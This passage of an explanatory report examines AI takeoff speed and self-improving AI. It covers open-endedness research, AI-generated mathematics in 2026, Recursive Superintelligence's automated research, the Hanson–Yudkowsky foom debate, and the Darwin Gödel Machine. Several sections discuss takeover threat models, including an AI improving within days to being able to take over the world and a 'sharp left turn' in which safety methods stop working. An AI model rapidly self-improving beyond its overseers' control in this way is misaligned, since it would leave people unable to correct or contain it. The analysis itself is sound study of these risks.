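The remaining claim is more modest and practical. A dataset that could teach a model to make discoveries is possible, but probably nobody could collect it efficiently in advance. Books and papers mostly record finished ideas, and rarely the false starts and changes of mind that led to them. A system has to learn discovery by doing it, adjusting to what it has already found. This claim is plausible, but it rests on judgement rather than on the definition.

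### Does superhuman AI need open-endedness?

"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" argues that because people and societies gain knowledge through open-ended invention, an AI that beats every human at a wide range of tasks must be capable of it too.

If the range of tasks includes research, such a system must be able to find new things, but the definition requires novelty to continue without end. A machine could outdo every human scientist for decades, then run out of discoveries and so fail to meet the definition. The finite version of open-endedness would include that machine, but it makes the requirement easy to meet. A fast takeoff would need novelty to last only for months. AdA's lasted about one month in a toy world, though it produced skill at games rather than better AI.

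A deeper difficulty is that whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. It is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs new and instructive. It is not open-ended for a mouse, which cannot learn anything from them, or for an alien who knows so much about the subject that it understands them immediately and is not surprised.

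Hughes and colleagues state that if an AI's work moved too far ahead for people to follow, it "would no longer be open-ended for human observers", because it would no longer be learnable. This is already true of AlphaGo's successor for average players, who cannot work out how to improve by studying it. An AI could therefore become too capable for humans to judge it open-ended, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that all superhuman AI must be open-ended.

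One solution is to let the system observe itself, which the paper allows. Hughes and colleagues note that a superhuman AI with a better memory might still find its own work open-ended long after people had stopped. This preserves the claim but makes it very hard to check, because people would have to rely on the machine's measure of its own surprise. Alternatively, all reasonable observers might eventually agree. Hughes and colleagues suggest that they would if their predictions came to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable explanation of the data. The paper leaves open whether real observers would agree.

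The requirement makes more sense as a condition on AI that is useful to people. Hughes and colleagues say that human observers should come first for safety, and that an open-ended system should help them keep understanding it. But a takeoff could happen without this, because an AI that nobody understood could still design a better one.

Hughes and colleagues deliberately drop the assumption that an open-ended system is evolutionary, though their definition overlaps with Soros and Stanley's four conditions for open-ended evolution. In their comparison, for example, learnability generalises the minimum requirement for reproduction, and novelty corresponds to the conditions that organisms create new opportunities and that nothing limits their complexity. Two of their three successes, AlphaGo and AdA, rely on reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things and a score strengthens whatever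 worked.

Their model for superhuman AI is the scientific method. Researchers form hypotheses from what they know, try to falsify them by experiment and record the results as new knowledge. In terms of this report's five questions, the hypotheses are what varies, and scientists choose ones they expect to be informative. Experiments select among them, and the literature keeps the results. The improver also gets better, since some discoveries are new instruments and methods.

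A defender of the evolutionary view can correctly reply that science is, on a broad enough definition, a form of cultural evolution in which hypotheses vary, experiments eliminate some of them and students learn the rest. But the variation in science is directed, and a generation can take minutes when an experiment consists of running a program. This process has little in common with the evolution of the bacteria or digital organisms whose slow progress was supposed to be a warning. The paper therefore supports the claim that a superhuman AI must be able to keep discovering things by some means. It gives no reason to think the means must be a population under natural selection, and it does not address how long the discoveries would take.

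### The forecast and the mathematics of 2026

Hughes and colleagues also believed that scaling alone would not be enough to reach superhuman AI. They expected the gains from training ever larger models on "passive data" (data already collected, rather than generated by a system as it acts) to level off soon, partly because developers might run out of good text and images.

AI has since produced a great deal of new mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and the model made headway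 on about 9 percent of them. Later in October, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Lance Fortnow described the refutation, which came with a computer-checked proof, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Genewein and colleagues list other results from 2026, including a proposed proof, written in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers.

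These results contradict one statement in the 2024 paper. Hughes and colleagues wrote that foundation models are limited in "generating novel, correct solutions" when the focus is narrow, such as in planning. Research mathematics is a narrow and exacting subject, and a model solved open problems in it.

The forecast itself is harder to judge, because it concerned passive data alone and developers also train such models by reinforcement learning. In mathematics, for example, a model can attempt many problems and a training program can reward the attempts that a checker accepts. The model then learns from its own attempts rather than from data collected in advance. Genewein and colleagues expect that such self-generated experience may get developers past a shortage of data fairly smoothly. Hughes and colleagues had named reinforcement learning as one route to open-endedness, so its success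 partly supports their argument. Progress did not level off, but nobody knows how far it would have gone with passive data alone.

The manuscripts are evidence against the claim that discovery needs a search that builds up an archive over many rounds, because single prompts leave no room for such a search, apart from whatever exploring the model does while it reasons. They are weaker evidence that the model is open-ended, because people posed the problems and a computer can check a formal proof. A real test would let the model choose its next problems based on its earlier results, then check whether its later work kept surprising mathematicians who had studied the earlier work. Until someone tries this at length, the results show that a large stock of unsolved problems can keep a model productive, but not what would happen when the stock ran low.

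### From a research programme to a company

Some of the people behind these ideas have since founded a company based on them, Recursive Superintelligence (or Recursive), which came out of stealth in May 2026. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) names as co-founders Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, and Tim Rocktäschel, a professor at University College London who had worked at Google DeepMind. Rocktäschel co-wrote the 2024 paper with seven others and also worked on AdA. Another co-founder, Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, worked on POET and later on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code.

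Clune published the plan in 2019, before the company existed, in *AI-GAs*, whose subtitle calls AI-generating algorithms an "alternate paradigm for producing general artificial intelligence". He proposed that people should build a process that produces AI instead of designing the AI themselves. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he treats "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" as two names for the same thing. Recursive justifies its approach by arguing that, as computing power and data grow, the field tends to replace methods that people design by hand with methods that AI finds.

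Recursive also appeals to Darwinian and cultural evolution, saying that each grows "an archive of interestingly different discoveries". These processes led from the first self-copying molecule to reasoning, language and science, and Recursive regards AI research as another such process, which people have so far carried out. Socher offers a simpler argument in the press release from Amazon (2026): "AI is code, and AI can code." That argument requires only an AI that writes better AI code than the people it replaces, and doesn't depend on evolution.

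Investors have backed the plan with $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV, formerly Google Ventures, and the venture firm Greycroft led the round, and the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia took part. In July Recursive committed $410 million to a multi-year contract for Amazon's cloud computing. Dina (2026) reports in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* that the company calls this the smallest such deal it will sign. The company, which has about thirty people, was putting nearly two-thirds of the money it raised into computing, which suggests that it expects running experiments to cost more than developing ideas.

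Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, reports Clune's estimate that self-improving AI has about a 10 percent chance of existing within two years and a 50 percent chance within five. Most of the probability in the five-year estimate therefore falls in the last three years, from mid-2028 to mid-2031. The estimate covers when the self-improvement loop will start, not how fast it would run. Clune has a stake in the answer, though even odds within five years are a modest forecast for a founder.

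The computer scientist Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, was more doubtful in the same article. Yang notes that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and sees checking the results as the real gap. If the AI cannot tell whether a change is good, an open-ended algorithm may stop after its first loop. The mathematics of October 2026 does not remove this doubt, because proofs are unusually easy to check.

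Recursive deliberately avoided the difficulty in its first published results by testing its system on three benchmarks with quick experiments and clear scores. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes how the system proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. The system follows many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones.

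| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Recursive's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train a small language model as well as possible in five minutes | 0.9372 (lower is better) | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Speed up 235 pieces of code that run on AI chips | 0.699 out of 1 | 0.754 |

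The system beat records that many people had worked on. The previous best NanoChat result came from a public project in which several dozen people used hundreds of AI agents. The gains ranged from less than 3 percent on the speedrun to 18 percent of the remaining distance to an estimated optimum on the chip code. In another NanoChat test, the system started from a deliberately basic design and still overtook the public project, reaching 0.9344. Recursive notes that the system may not have rediscovered the public techniques independently, since its language models may already have learned many of them.

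It is also uncertain how well such discoveries transfer to larger models. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by AI models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, and Prime Intellect, which published it, expresses no strong conviction that methods developed this way would scale up or be used in real training.

In October 2026 Recursive followed with a usable product, Flint, a free coding model that runs on a laptop. Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, attributes the account of Flint's development to the company. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, the company's automated research system, now called the Eureka Machine, helped develop nearly every part of the model, and a small team of people and agents finished it in under four months. Flint has 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns,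 and uses 2.5 billion of them for each piece of text. It has the best scores on the coding tests that Recursive reports among models that have fewer than 50 billion parameters and also use only some of them at a time.

The Eureka Machine chose Flint's architecture by comparing configurations for speed and coding performance. After training, it found a way to compress the model in about half as many training steps as the company's standard method, while keeping the model's average score within 0.7 points of the original. It then wrote specialised code to run the compressed model on particular chips. Each improvement made the next more valuable.

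The Eureka Machine's method is much closer to the science described in the 2024 paper than to the evolution described on the company's home page. It makes directed changes and tests them against goals people set. No one has yet shown that it can supply its own goals, which is where the artificial worlds in the last section fell short.

Nor has it shown that it can improve itself. In the interview *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, one of Recursive's founders distinguishes recursive self-improvement, "which no one has yet achieved", from using AI to make something else better, which is "just improvement". Flint fits the second description, because the Eureka Machine helped to build it but Recursive has not reported that Flint made the Eureka Machine better at research. The company says its goal is a research process that improves with each model it produces, and describes Flint as the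 starting point.

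## Human evolution as evidence for a sudden rise in AI capability

Nobody has yet built software that keeps improving itself, so people who expect a fast takeoff often cite the rise of humans as a precedent. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes it as the usual evidence that AI progress could be sudden. Our ape-like ancestors were no more capable than chimpanzees, yet within a geologically short time humans had language, art and science and dominated the world.

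### The debate of 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "go foom", in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. Hanson summarised the disputed claim as the idea that a single computer could go within a few days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

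Yudkowsky's case begins with what he calls an optimisation process, which is anything that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Randomly shuffling a car's atoms would almost never produce anything that moves, so a process that produces cars is powerful. Natural selection and human thought are both optimisation processes. He distinguishes the products of such a process, like cats and beavers, from the process itself, which in biology is mutation, recombination and reproduction.

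On this account, evolution and human thought have produced increasingly complex things for almost all of history, while the processes themselves have hardly changed. Each new adaptation made others possible, but organisms did not redesign natural selection. The rare changes to how evolution works, such as cells, DNA and sex, began new eras in the history of life. Scientific discoveries likewise lead to more discoveries, but the brains that make them have the same structure as those of the first farmers. Yudkowsky compares this to a search in which "the jumper doesn't change its legs" as it leaps between islands, where good islands tend to lie near better ones.

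An AI that could rewrite its own code would change the process that improves it. If a fixed process adds m units of ability per month, ability after t months is y = mt. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the ability already reached, then dy/dt = my, and ability grows as e^(mt). With m at 0.1, over 100 months the fixed process adds 10 units, while the compounding one multiplies its starting ability by about 22,000.

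Human progress was already accelerating with a fixed brain, so Yudkowsky expected a self-rewriting AI either to fizzle out or to explode. He thought a gradual takeoff would need "an exactly right law of diminishing returns". This is too strong, because many laws of diminishing returns give steady growth that neither stalls nor explodes. For example, if the rate of improvement grows with the square root of ability, ability grows with the square of time.

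Yudkowsky used human evolution mainly to answer the objection that each improvement might be far harder to make than the last. He argued that natural selection had acted on our ancestors with roughly constant strength and that their brains had improved at a steady or rising rate, growing about fivefold in some five million years. So improvements did not seem to get steeply harder on the way to human intelligence. He added that a successful AI might expand onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

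This inference assumes that selection for intelligence stayed constant, which *Seq rerun AI go foom* questions. If selection grew stronger, perhaps because people increasingly competed with other clever people, further gains could have become harder to achieve even though the pace stayed steady. Lenski's bacteria also showed sharply diminishing returns under constant conditions. At best, then, Yudkowsky identified a fact about the evolution of primate brains that may not be true of optimisation in general.

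He was more cautious about the gap between humans and chimpanzees. In 2008 he wrote that it "lightly suggests" a critical threshold, where a few last changes make a mind far more powerful. He pointed out that a few million years is long enough for many adaptations to accumulate, and that the comparison might not apply at all to AI built by programmers.

### Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky had contrasted superficial analogies with reasoning about causes. Hanson rejected the contrast. He argued that all reasoning about something new relies on abstraction, which means ignoring some details. To predict how hard a hammer hits, you need its length and the mass of its head. To tell whether it is safe to hold up in a thunderstorm, you need to know whether it conducts electricity. Its texture is superficial in both cases but crucial if you want to hang it on a wall as art. The important question is therefore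 which abstraction suits the forecast.

Hanson preferred the abstractions of economics, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades on other growing systems. He thought that, in economic terms, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar to the arrival of machine minds. Yudkowsky's distinction between a process and its products was new and untested. Hanson warned that new abstractions are easy to invent, so people should check them on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future.

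Hanson proposed checking Yudkowsky's account against history. If changes to the optimisation process drive growth, the largest accelerations should coincide with the start of natural selection and of human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He listed five major events from the fossil record. The first cells and the first sexually reproducing complex cells match Yudkowsky's account, but the other three, including the first animals, do not appear in it. The check is weak because a fossil's date does not show how fast anything was growing.

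Hanson's modern example was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought the feedback from better tools to better toolmaking had been too weak, since a mouse helps its inventor far less than a better brain would.

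Yudkowsky also asked how anyone could have predicted human intelligence using only ideas tested before it existed. Hanson admitted that an observer in that position might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast. This concession is important because established ideas can miss an unprecedented event, but it doesn't favour any particular forecast, since most untested ideas are wrong.

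Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than their debate might suggest. As Yudkowsky describes it, Hanson's extrapolation from past transitions pointed to an economy that doubles every month, and so grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Yudkowsky thought this too slow for self-rewriting AI. They differed more sharply over who would benefit. Hanson expected innovations to spread among many firms and machines, because people copy each other's inventions. Useful genes cannot cross between species in this way, which is partly why early humans got so far ahead of chimpanzees.

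Neither position requires open-ended evolution. Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff because self-rewriting AI would differ from evolution, and his argument doesn't depend on a population, an archive or a supply of new problems. It does require improvements to continue for long enough. He found it suspiciously convenient to suppose that an AI would run out of easy improvements at or below human level. This is a fair objection to where some people place the limit, but it doesn't establish the actual limit.

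### The sharp left turn

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares later used human history as a precedent for AI rather than a contrast. He argued that AI might take a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities would suddenly broaden and the methods that had kept it safe would stop working. Only the sudden gain in ability matters for takeoff speed.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) reconstructs the argument from human evolution before criticising it. Natural selection is a slow outer process that produced a much faster inner one, the learning brain. Through learning, people soon achieved far more than natural selection had built into them. Developers train AI with another outer process, gradient descent, which makes repeated small adjustments to a neural network's numbers to reduce its errors. According to the argument, training will eventually produce something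 inside the network that gains abilities much faster than gradient descent can add them. The AI would then advance rapidly during a short stretch of training, as civilisation did during a short stretch of evolution.

This argument differs from the 2008 one because it does not require the AI to rewrite itself. People built cities with brains much like those of their hunter-gatherer ancestors, and an AI's capabilities might rise in a similar way without changes to its code or training method. The human precedent is therefore evidence for a sudden rise in capability, but not for recursive self-improvement.

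### Pope's objection

Pope agrees that humans took a sharp left turn and explains it by a bottleneck in evolution. In a species without culture, each generation goes through the same sequence:

1. Animals are born and learn throughout their lives, making billions of small adjustments to their brains.
2. They die, and everything they learned is lost.
3. Some have left more offspring than others, which slightly changes the mix of genes in the next generation.

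Genes cannot record what an individual learned, so each generation starts again. But before they die, humans teach some of what they know to the young. Children then learn from better material than their parents had, so knowledge can accumulate.

To estimate how much difference this makes, Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which he considers conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years. Each brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn becomes part of humanity's lasting knowledge, culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

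The result depends heavily on the share of knowledge that people pass on, and Pope offers no evidence for the share he assumes. If people passed on only a billionth of what they learned, cultural evolution would be about as fast as genetic evolution. The calculation also counts one update in one brain as equal to one round of selection across a whole species, although Pope thinks the brain's update is probably worth more. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but his explanation requires only that culture was much faster than genetic evolution, and the technological progress of the last few thousand years leaves little doubt that it was.

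Pope mainly argues that AI training has no comparable bottleneck. To recreate the bottleneck, a developer would have to let an AI learn for billions of steps, delete it, slightly change the design and start again. Developers instead use most of their computing power to train one large model directly, and the model retains what it learns.

AI developers do lose some earlier training by starting each new model from scratch, but reusing it would gain them little, because each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before. If each used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used about a ninth as much as the newest, and even perfect reuse of their training would add only 11 percent. Pope concludes that AI research has no untapped resource, a billion times larger than the one already in use, that someone could suddenly start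 using.

Experiments with nested learning also suggest that such an imbalance would be inefficient. Pope cites model-agnostic meta-learning, a method that prepares a network to learn new tasks quickly. Its inner loop used 10 to 40 times more computation than its outer loop, but later researchers removed almost all the inner computation and got about the same performance.

A smaller bottleneck may be that AI agents can learn a lot during a task but lose it when the task ends, unless they keep notes or a developer uses the results in training. Better ways to keep this knowledge could speed up progress. By Pope's reasoning, though, a jump on the human scale would require companies to use perhaps a billion times as much computing power to run agents as to train them, and no company does that.

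### What changed in humans?

Pope concludes that if we understand why humans advanced so suddenly, and if that cause is absent from AI development, then human evolution is not evidence about how fast AI will develop. Critics of his essay questioned whether we understand the cause.

Many animals pass on learned behaviour, as when young lions watch adults hunt. The critics argued that if removing the genetic bottleneck were enough, other species that learn from their parents should have built civilisations too. One answer is that for a civilisation to develop, each generation must pass on more than it received. A young lion may end up hunting about as well as its mother, but a person can describe a hunt to people who were not there, and those people can add their own ideas.

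Biologists have proposed several explanations for what made this possible. Rivalry within groups may have favoured people who were good at predicting and manipulating others, which in turn made people harder to predict. Living in larger groups may have had a similar effect. Selection against aggression may have allowed people to cooperate on a larger scale. General reasoning and cumulative culture seem to have appeared at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which was responsible. If a small change in the brain made culture possible, human evolution may have involved a threshold after all.

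The process of improvement clearly changed as humans evolved, and it is still continuing. Genetic variation is blind, but people partly direct the changes they try. They can judge a tool by using it for an afternoon, without waiting for natural selection to act through births and deaths. Knowledge survives in memory, teaching and writing as well as in genes. Writing and science also made people better at discovery, although their brains changed little.

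The only known sudden rise in capability came through human cultural evolution, which is open-ended, so it can be cited as evidence that takeoff requires open-ended evolution. Pope's explanation weakens this argument. He attributes the suddenness to people beginning to keep what they had learned, which software can do without a culture.

### Mowshowitz's response

Pope's objection still allows for a fast takeoff, which Pope says could happen in two ways. AI systems could contribute to AI research until they do more of it than people, or they could seek out new training data that makes them more capable. An AI trying to improve at bioengineering, for example, might gather and analyse biological data much faster than human scientists. Pope expects both routes to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, because neither would release a process thousands or millions of times faster than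 anything before it.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that this concedes much of what Pope had argued against. He compared AI systems that help with AI research to people working out how to train other people, and AI systems that seek out data to people creating lessons for their children. Pope attributes the human leap to these mechanisms, and Mowshowitz thought that in AI they would produce a change sharp enough to count as a left turn.

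Mowshowitz also argued that if civilisation had taken millions of years to reach its present level through slow, steady gains, people would surely take this as a reason to expect slow progress in AI. If so, the sudden rise that actually happened must be some reason to expect fast progress.

Pope answered that a forecaster should work out what caused the human leap and ask whether the same causes would have the same effect in AI development, rather than judge by overall resemblance. The principle that more optimisation produces faster progress applies to both human evolution and AI. It predicts a leap in human evolution, because culture suddenly made an enormous amount of learning useful, but a continuation of current trends in AI, where computing power has grown by more regular steps. Pope replied to the thought experiment that such a slow history was close to impossible and would overturn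 nearly everything he believed about how abilities develop.

To put the disagreement in numbers, suppose you think there is a one in five chance that fast learners generally tend to outrun the processes that build them, and that this tendency, if it exists, made a sudden human rise almost certain. Pope thinks the bottleneck made the rise almost certain even without the tendency, in which case the rise should leave your estimate at one in five. But if the bottleneck alone had only an even chance of producing a sudden rise, your estimate should go up to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one in three.

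Pope's conclusion therefore depends on near-certainty that the bottleneck was sufficient. That is hard to justify while the biology is unsettled, so Mowshowitz is probably right that the human case is some evidence. The example also shows that the effect of this evidence can be modest, since someone who began with serious doubts about a general tendency would still have them.

The exchange also produced a more useful account of what might limit AI. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, had argued that language models could not yet learn on their own as AlphaZero does, and thought a fast takeoff might follow if that changed. Pope thinks a model can keep learning from the best of its own outputs, as models trained on checked proofs do, for as long as the evaluator's scores reflect real quality.

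Pope expects that, outside subjects like chess and mathematics, the scores will reflect real quality less and less until further training stops helping. Self-improving AI would then stall because results are hard to check, which is the reason Zitong Yang gave. A supply of new problems, which the artificial worlds lacked, would not by itself prevent that.

### Christiano's argument about selection

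The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a different explanation of the human leap in 2018. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, he gives some weight to the idea that humans acquired a "secret sauce" of intelligence that chimpanzees lack. But he thinks the comparison overlooks what natural selection was favouring. In his view, chimpanzees are bad at making technology, doing science and building up a culture because selection did little to make them good at these things, so their poor performance doesn't show how useful a brain of that size could have been.

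*Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures" argument. If a breeder selected dogs for coat colour for a century and then switched to herding, herding ability might rise sharply soon after the switch, even though the breeding was no faster than before. Similarly, once selection began to favour the abilities behind technology, those abilities could improve quickly even if brains had been improving steadily all along.

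AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so Christiano expects AI at a "chimpanzee" stage to be far more useful than a chimpanzee, and later gains to look less like a leap. The gradual progress he expects could still be quick, since he calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year, much faster than the world economy grows now. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

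A critic can ask whether a simple change would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. If so, natural selection may have missed it because the benefits of culture take generations to appear, while selection favours whatever helps an animal reproduce now. Developers who plan ahead could find similar changes to AI systems early, as Christiano's argument requires. If no simple change would have been enough, a real threshold might separate chimpanzees from humans, and AI might have to cross it too.

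Developers can also be short-sighted. For example, they might train models mainly to answer questions and only later train them to plan and run experiments. The ability to plan and run experiments could then rise steeply, for the same reason that herding ability would in the dogs. So Christiano's argument that a sudden jump is less likely applies only to abilities that developers have pursued all along.

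### Which inferences survive?

Before Pope's essay, Anson Ho reviewed the many ways people use evolution to forecast takeoff. Ho listed seven similarities and seven differences between evolution and AI development, and sorted them by what they compare. Some concern the outer process that searches for an intelligent system, such as natural selection or human research. Others concern the system itself or its effects on the world. Sorting them helps because a similarity in one respect often isn't evidence of a similarity in another. For example, a neural network might learn much as a brain does but have a very different effect on the economy.

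The safest inference from human evolution is that a blind process can produce human-level intelligence. Ho cites researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate that evolution, from the earliest animals to modern humans, performed the equivalent of about 10^41 calculations. If natural selection could produce general intelligence with that much computation, people who design AI deliberately should need no more. This is a very loose upper limit, since the largest training runs at the end of 2021 used about 10^24 calculations. The limit is more informative about whether and when such AI could arrive than about how fast it would improve afterwards.

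A selection effect complicates even this inference. Only intelligent beings can ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, so they will always find that it evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was. Complex learning and memory are better evidence, because they evolved separately in several groups of animals. This suggests that some parts of intelligence are not extremely hard to evolve, but the last step to human ability may still have been hard.

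Comparisons of brain size are less reliable. Several writers rank animals by their number of neurons and use the ranking to predict the abilities of larger AI systems. The ranking works for humans, who have about 86 billion neurons, three times as many as chimpanzees, but not for African elephants, which have about 250 billion. It also mixes ability with circumstances, because an animal may be capable of things it never needs to do in its natural surroundings.

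A threshold in general intelligence is possible but unproven. In biology, a small change in one quantity can sometimes cause a large change in another, which is how guinea pigs come to have different numbers of toes. Such examples usually involve single traits, so they are weak evidence for a threshold in general intelligence.

Whether a change counts as sudden also depends on what you measure. Ho gives the example of lighting, where overall efficiency rose fairly smoothly while the efficiency of LEDs rose sharply. Similarly, human brains grew over millions of years, but human tools became more sophisticated much more abruptly. Forecasters could therefore cite human evolution as evidence for either a gradual or a sudden takeoff, depending on whether they compared it with AI's internal abilities or its effects.

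Ho thinks evolution is more useful for showing that something is plausible than for quantifying it, and that we would need to know much more to use it as rigorous evidence. This seems right, particularly for the speed of takeoff.

### How fast would "as fast as humans" be?

A forecast based on human evolution has to convert evolutionary time into the time scale of AI research. The first neurons appeared roughly 500 million years ago, and the growth of the human brain took about 5 million years, or 1 percent of that time. One percent of the 70 years of AI research is about eight months, which is roughly a fast takeoff.

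But other choices are just as reasonable. Tools became much more sophisticated only within the last few tens of thousands of years. If the leap took 50,000 years, the same conversion gives less than three days. Counting generations instead of years gives a much longer time. Five million years is about 250,000 human generations of 20 years each. If one generation corresponds to one training run, and a run takes a month, the equivalent leap in AI would take more than 20,000 years.

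Researchers cannot tell from the human case which conversion is correct, because humans are the only known example of a species that developed technology. With several independent examples, they could check whether the leap usually took a similar share of the time before it or a similar number of generations. They could also separate its possible causes by checking whether it followed a change in brains, in teaching or in what selection favoured.

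Human evolution shows that much faster progress can follow a long period of slow progress. An observer who had measured only the pace of genetic change would have badly underestimated what people could build in 10,000 years. This is a good reason not to treat the pace of evolution as a speed limit for AI, but it doesn't justify expecting AI to take off within months, because that depends on how quickly AI systems can find and test improvements.

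## The Darwin Gödel Machine and other programs that rewrite their own code

Programs that find and test improvements to their own code already exist on a small scale. The most direct experiment on whether they need open-ended search used the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a coding agent that rewrites itself. Its developers ran it with and without an archive of past designs. They also ran a version in which the original, unmodified agent made every change.

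### From proof to testing

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that looks for rewrites. It starts with a formal description of its code, its surroundings and its goal, and searches for a proof that changing its code will help it reach the goal. It makes a change only after finding such a proof.

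The machine must prove that switching to the new code now is better than continuing to search. Proving that the new code beats the old is not enough, because the search might find a better change later. Schmidhuber therefore concludes in *Goedel Machines* that the machine's rewrites are globally optimal, within the limits of what anyone can prove. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine would have to pass up a good change if it could not prove that the change was good.

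A proof that a change serves a stated goal does not show that the machine can solve a problem beyond its resources, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out.

In practice, almost no useful change to an AI system comes with a proof that it will help. Suppose a programmer gives a coding agent a new tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how developers trained the agent's language model, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes the need for proof as an impractical assumption. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. Its program makes a change first and then runs the new version on a set of programming tasks.

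Testing shows only that a change helped on the tasks in the test. A program that relies on testing can also get stuck at a design that no single change improves, a problem the archive is meant to solve.

### How the loop works

The agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which includes its instructions, tools and procedure for working through a task. The DGM could rewrite all of this code but could not change the language model. The first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had only two tools. One ran commands, and the other could display, create or completely overwrite a file.

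Each iteration has four steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive, partly by chance.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes that change to a copy of its own code.
3. The program tests the child on 10 tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more tasks, and the strongest agents on one of the benchmarks get another 140.
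4. Any child that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The choice of parent balances success against neglect. For an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children, the weight is:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent's chance of being picked is its weight divided by the total of all the weights. An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine working children has a weight of 0.050. One that solves only 20 percent but has no children has a weight of 0.047, so it is almost as likely to become a parent. Only agents with perfect scores have no chance, since they have nothing left to improve on the test.

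The DGM is Darwinian in that it keeps a varied population and lets weak members reproduce. But its variation is directed, because a language model chooses each change after examining a failure. The DGM therefore tests whether it helps to keep an archive and explore weaker designs, but not whether software needs blind mutation or natural selection.

### One line of descent

In the ancestry of the best agent on one benchmark, an early change made the agent check whether its solution had altered any source code and try again if it hadn't. The next change let it view selected lines of a file. Agent 24 then gained a tool for replacing one exact piece of text, so it no longer had to overwrite the whole file. Many later agents descended from Agent 24.

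Later changes in the same line dealt with longer and harder tasks. One made the agent summarise the conversation when it grew too long for the language model. Another made it produce up to three solutions, test each and use a language model to choose between close candidates. A third let it take its earlier attempts into account when making new ones.

At iterations 4 and 56, the new agent in this line scored lower than its parent. The DGM kept both agents and built new ones from them, and their descendants eventually beat every earlier agent. A rule that accepted only improvements would have ended the line at iteration 4.

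These dips resemble the harmful mutations that came just before EQU in some Avida populations, but the evidence is weaker. Lenski and colleagues reversed such a mutation and confirmed that EQU depended on it, whereas Zhang and colleagues report no similar check. They also acknowledge that scores are noisy, since a language model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. A child could therefore score below its parent without being any worse.

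### Gains and costs

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (real problems from Python software projects) and Polyglot (programming exercises in several languages). On SWE-bench, the score rose from 20 to 50 percent. OpenHands, a leading open-source agent designed by people, scored 51 percent on the same 200 tasks. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark.

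These scores are out of date because language models have improved greatly since 2025. The comparisons between versions of the DGM are still useful because all the versions used the same models.

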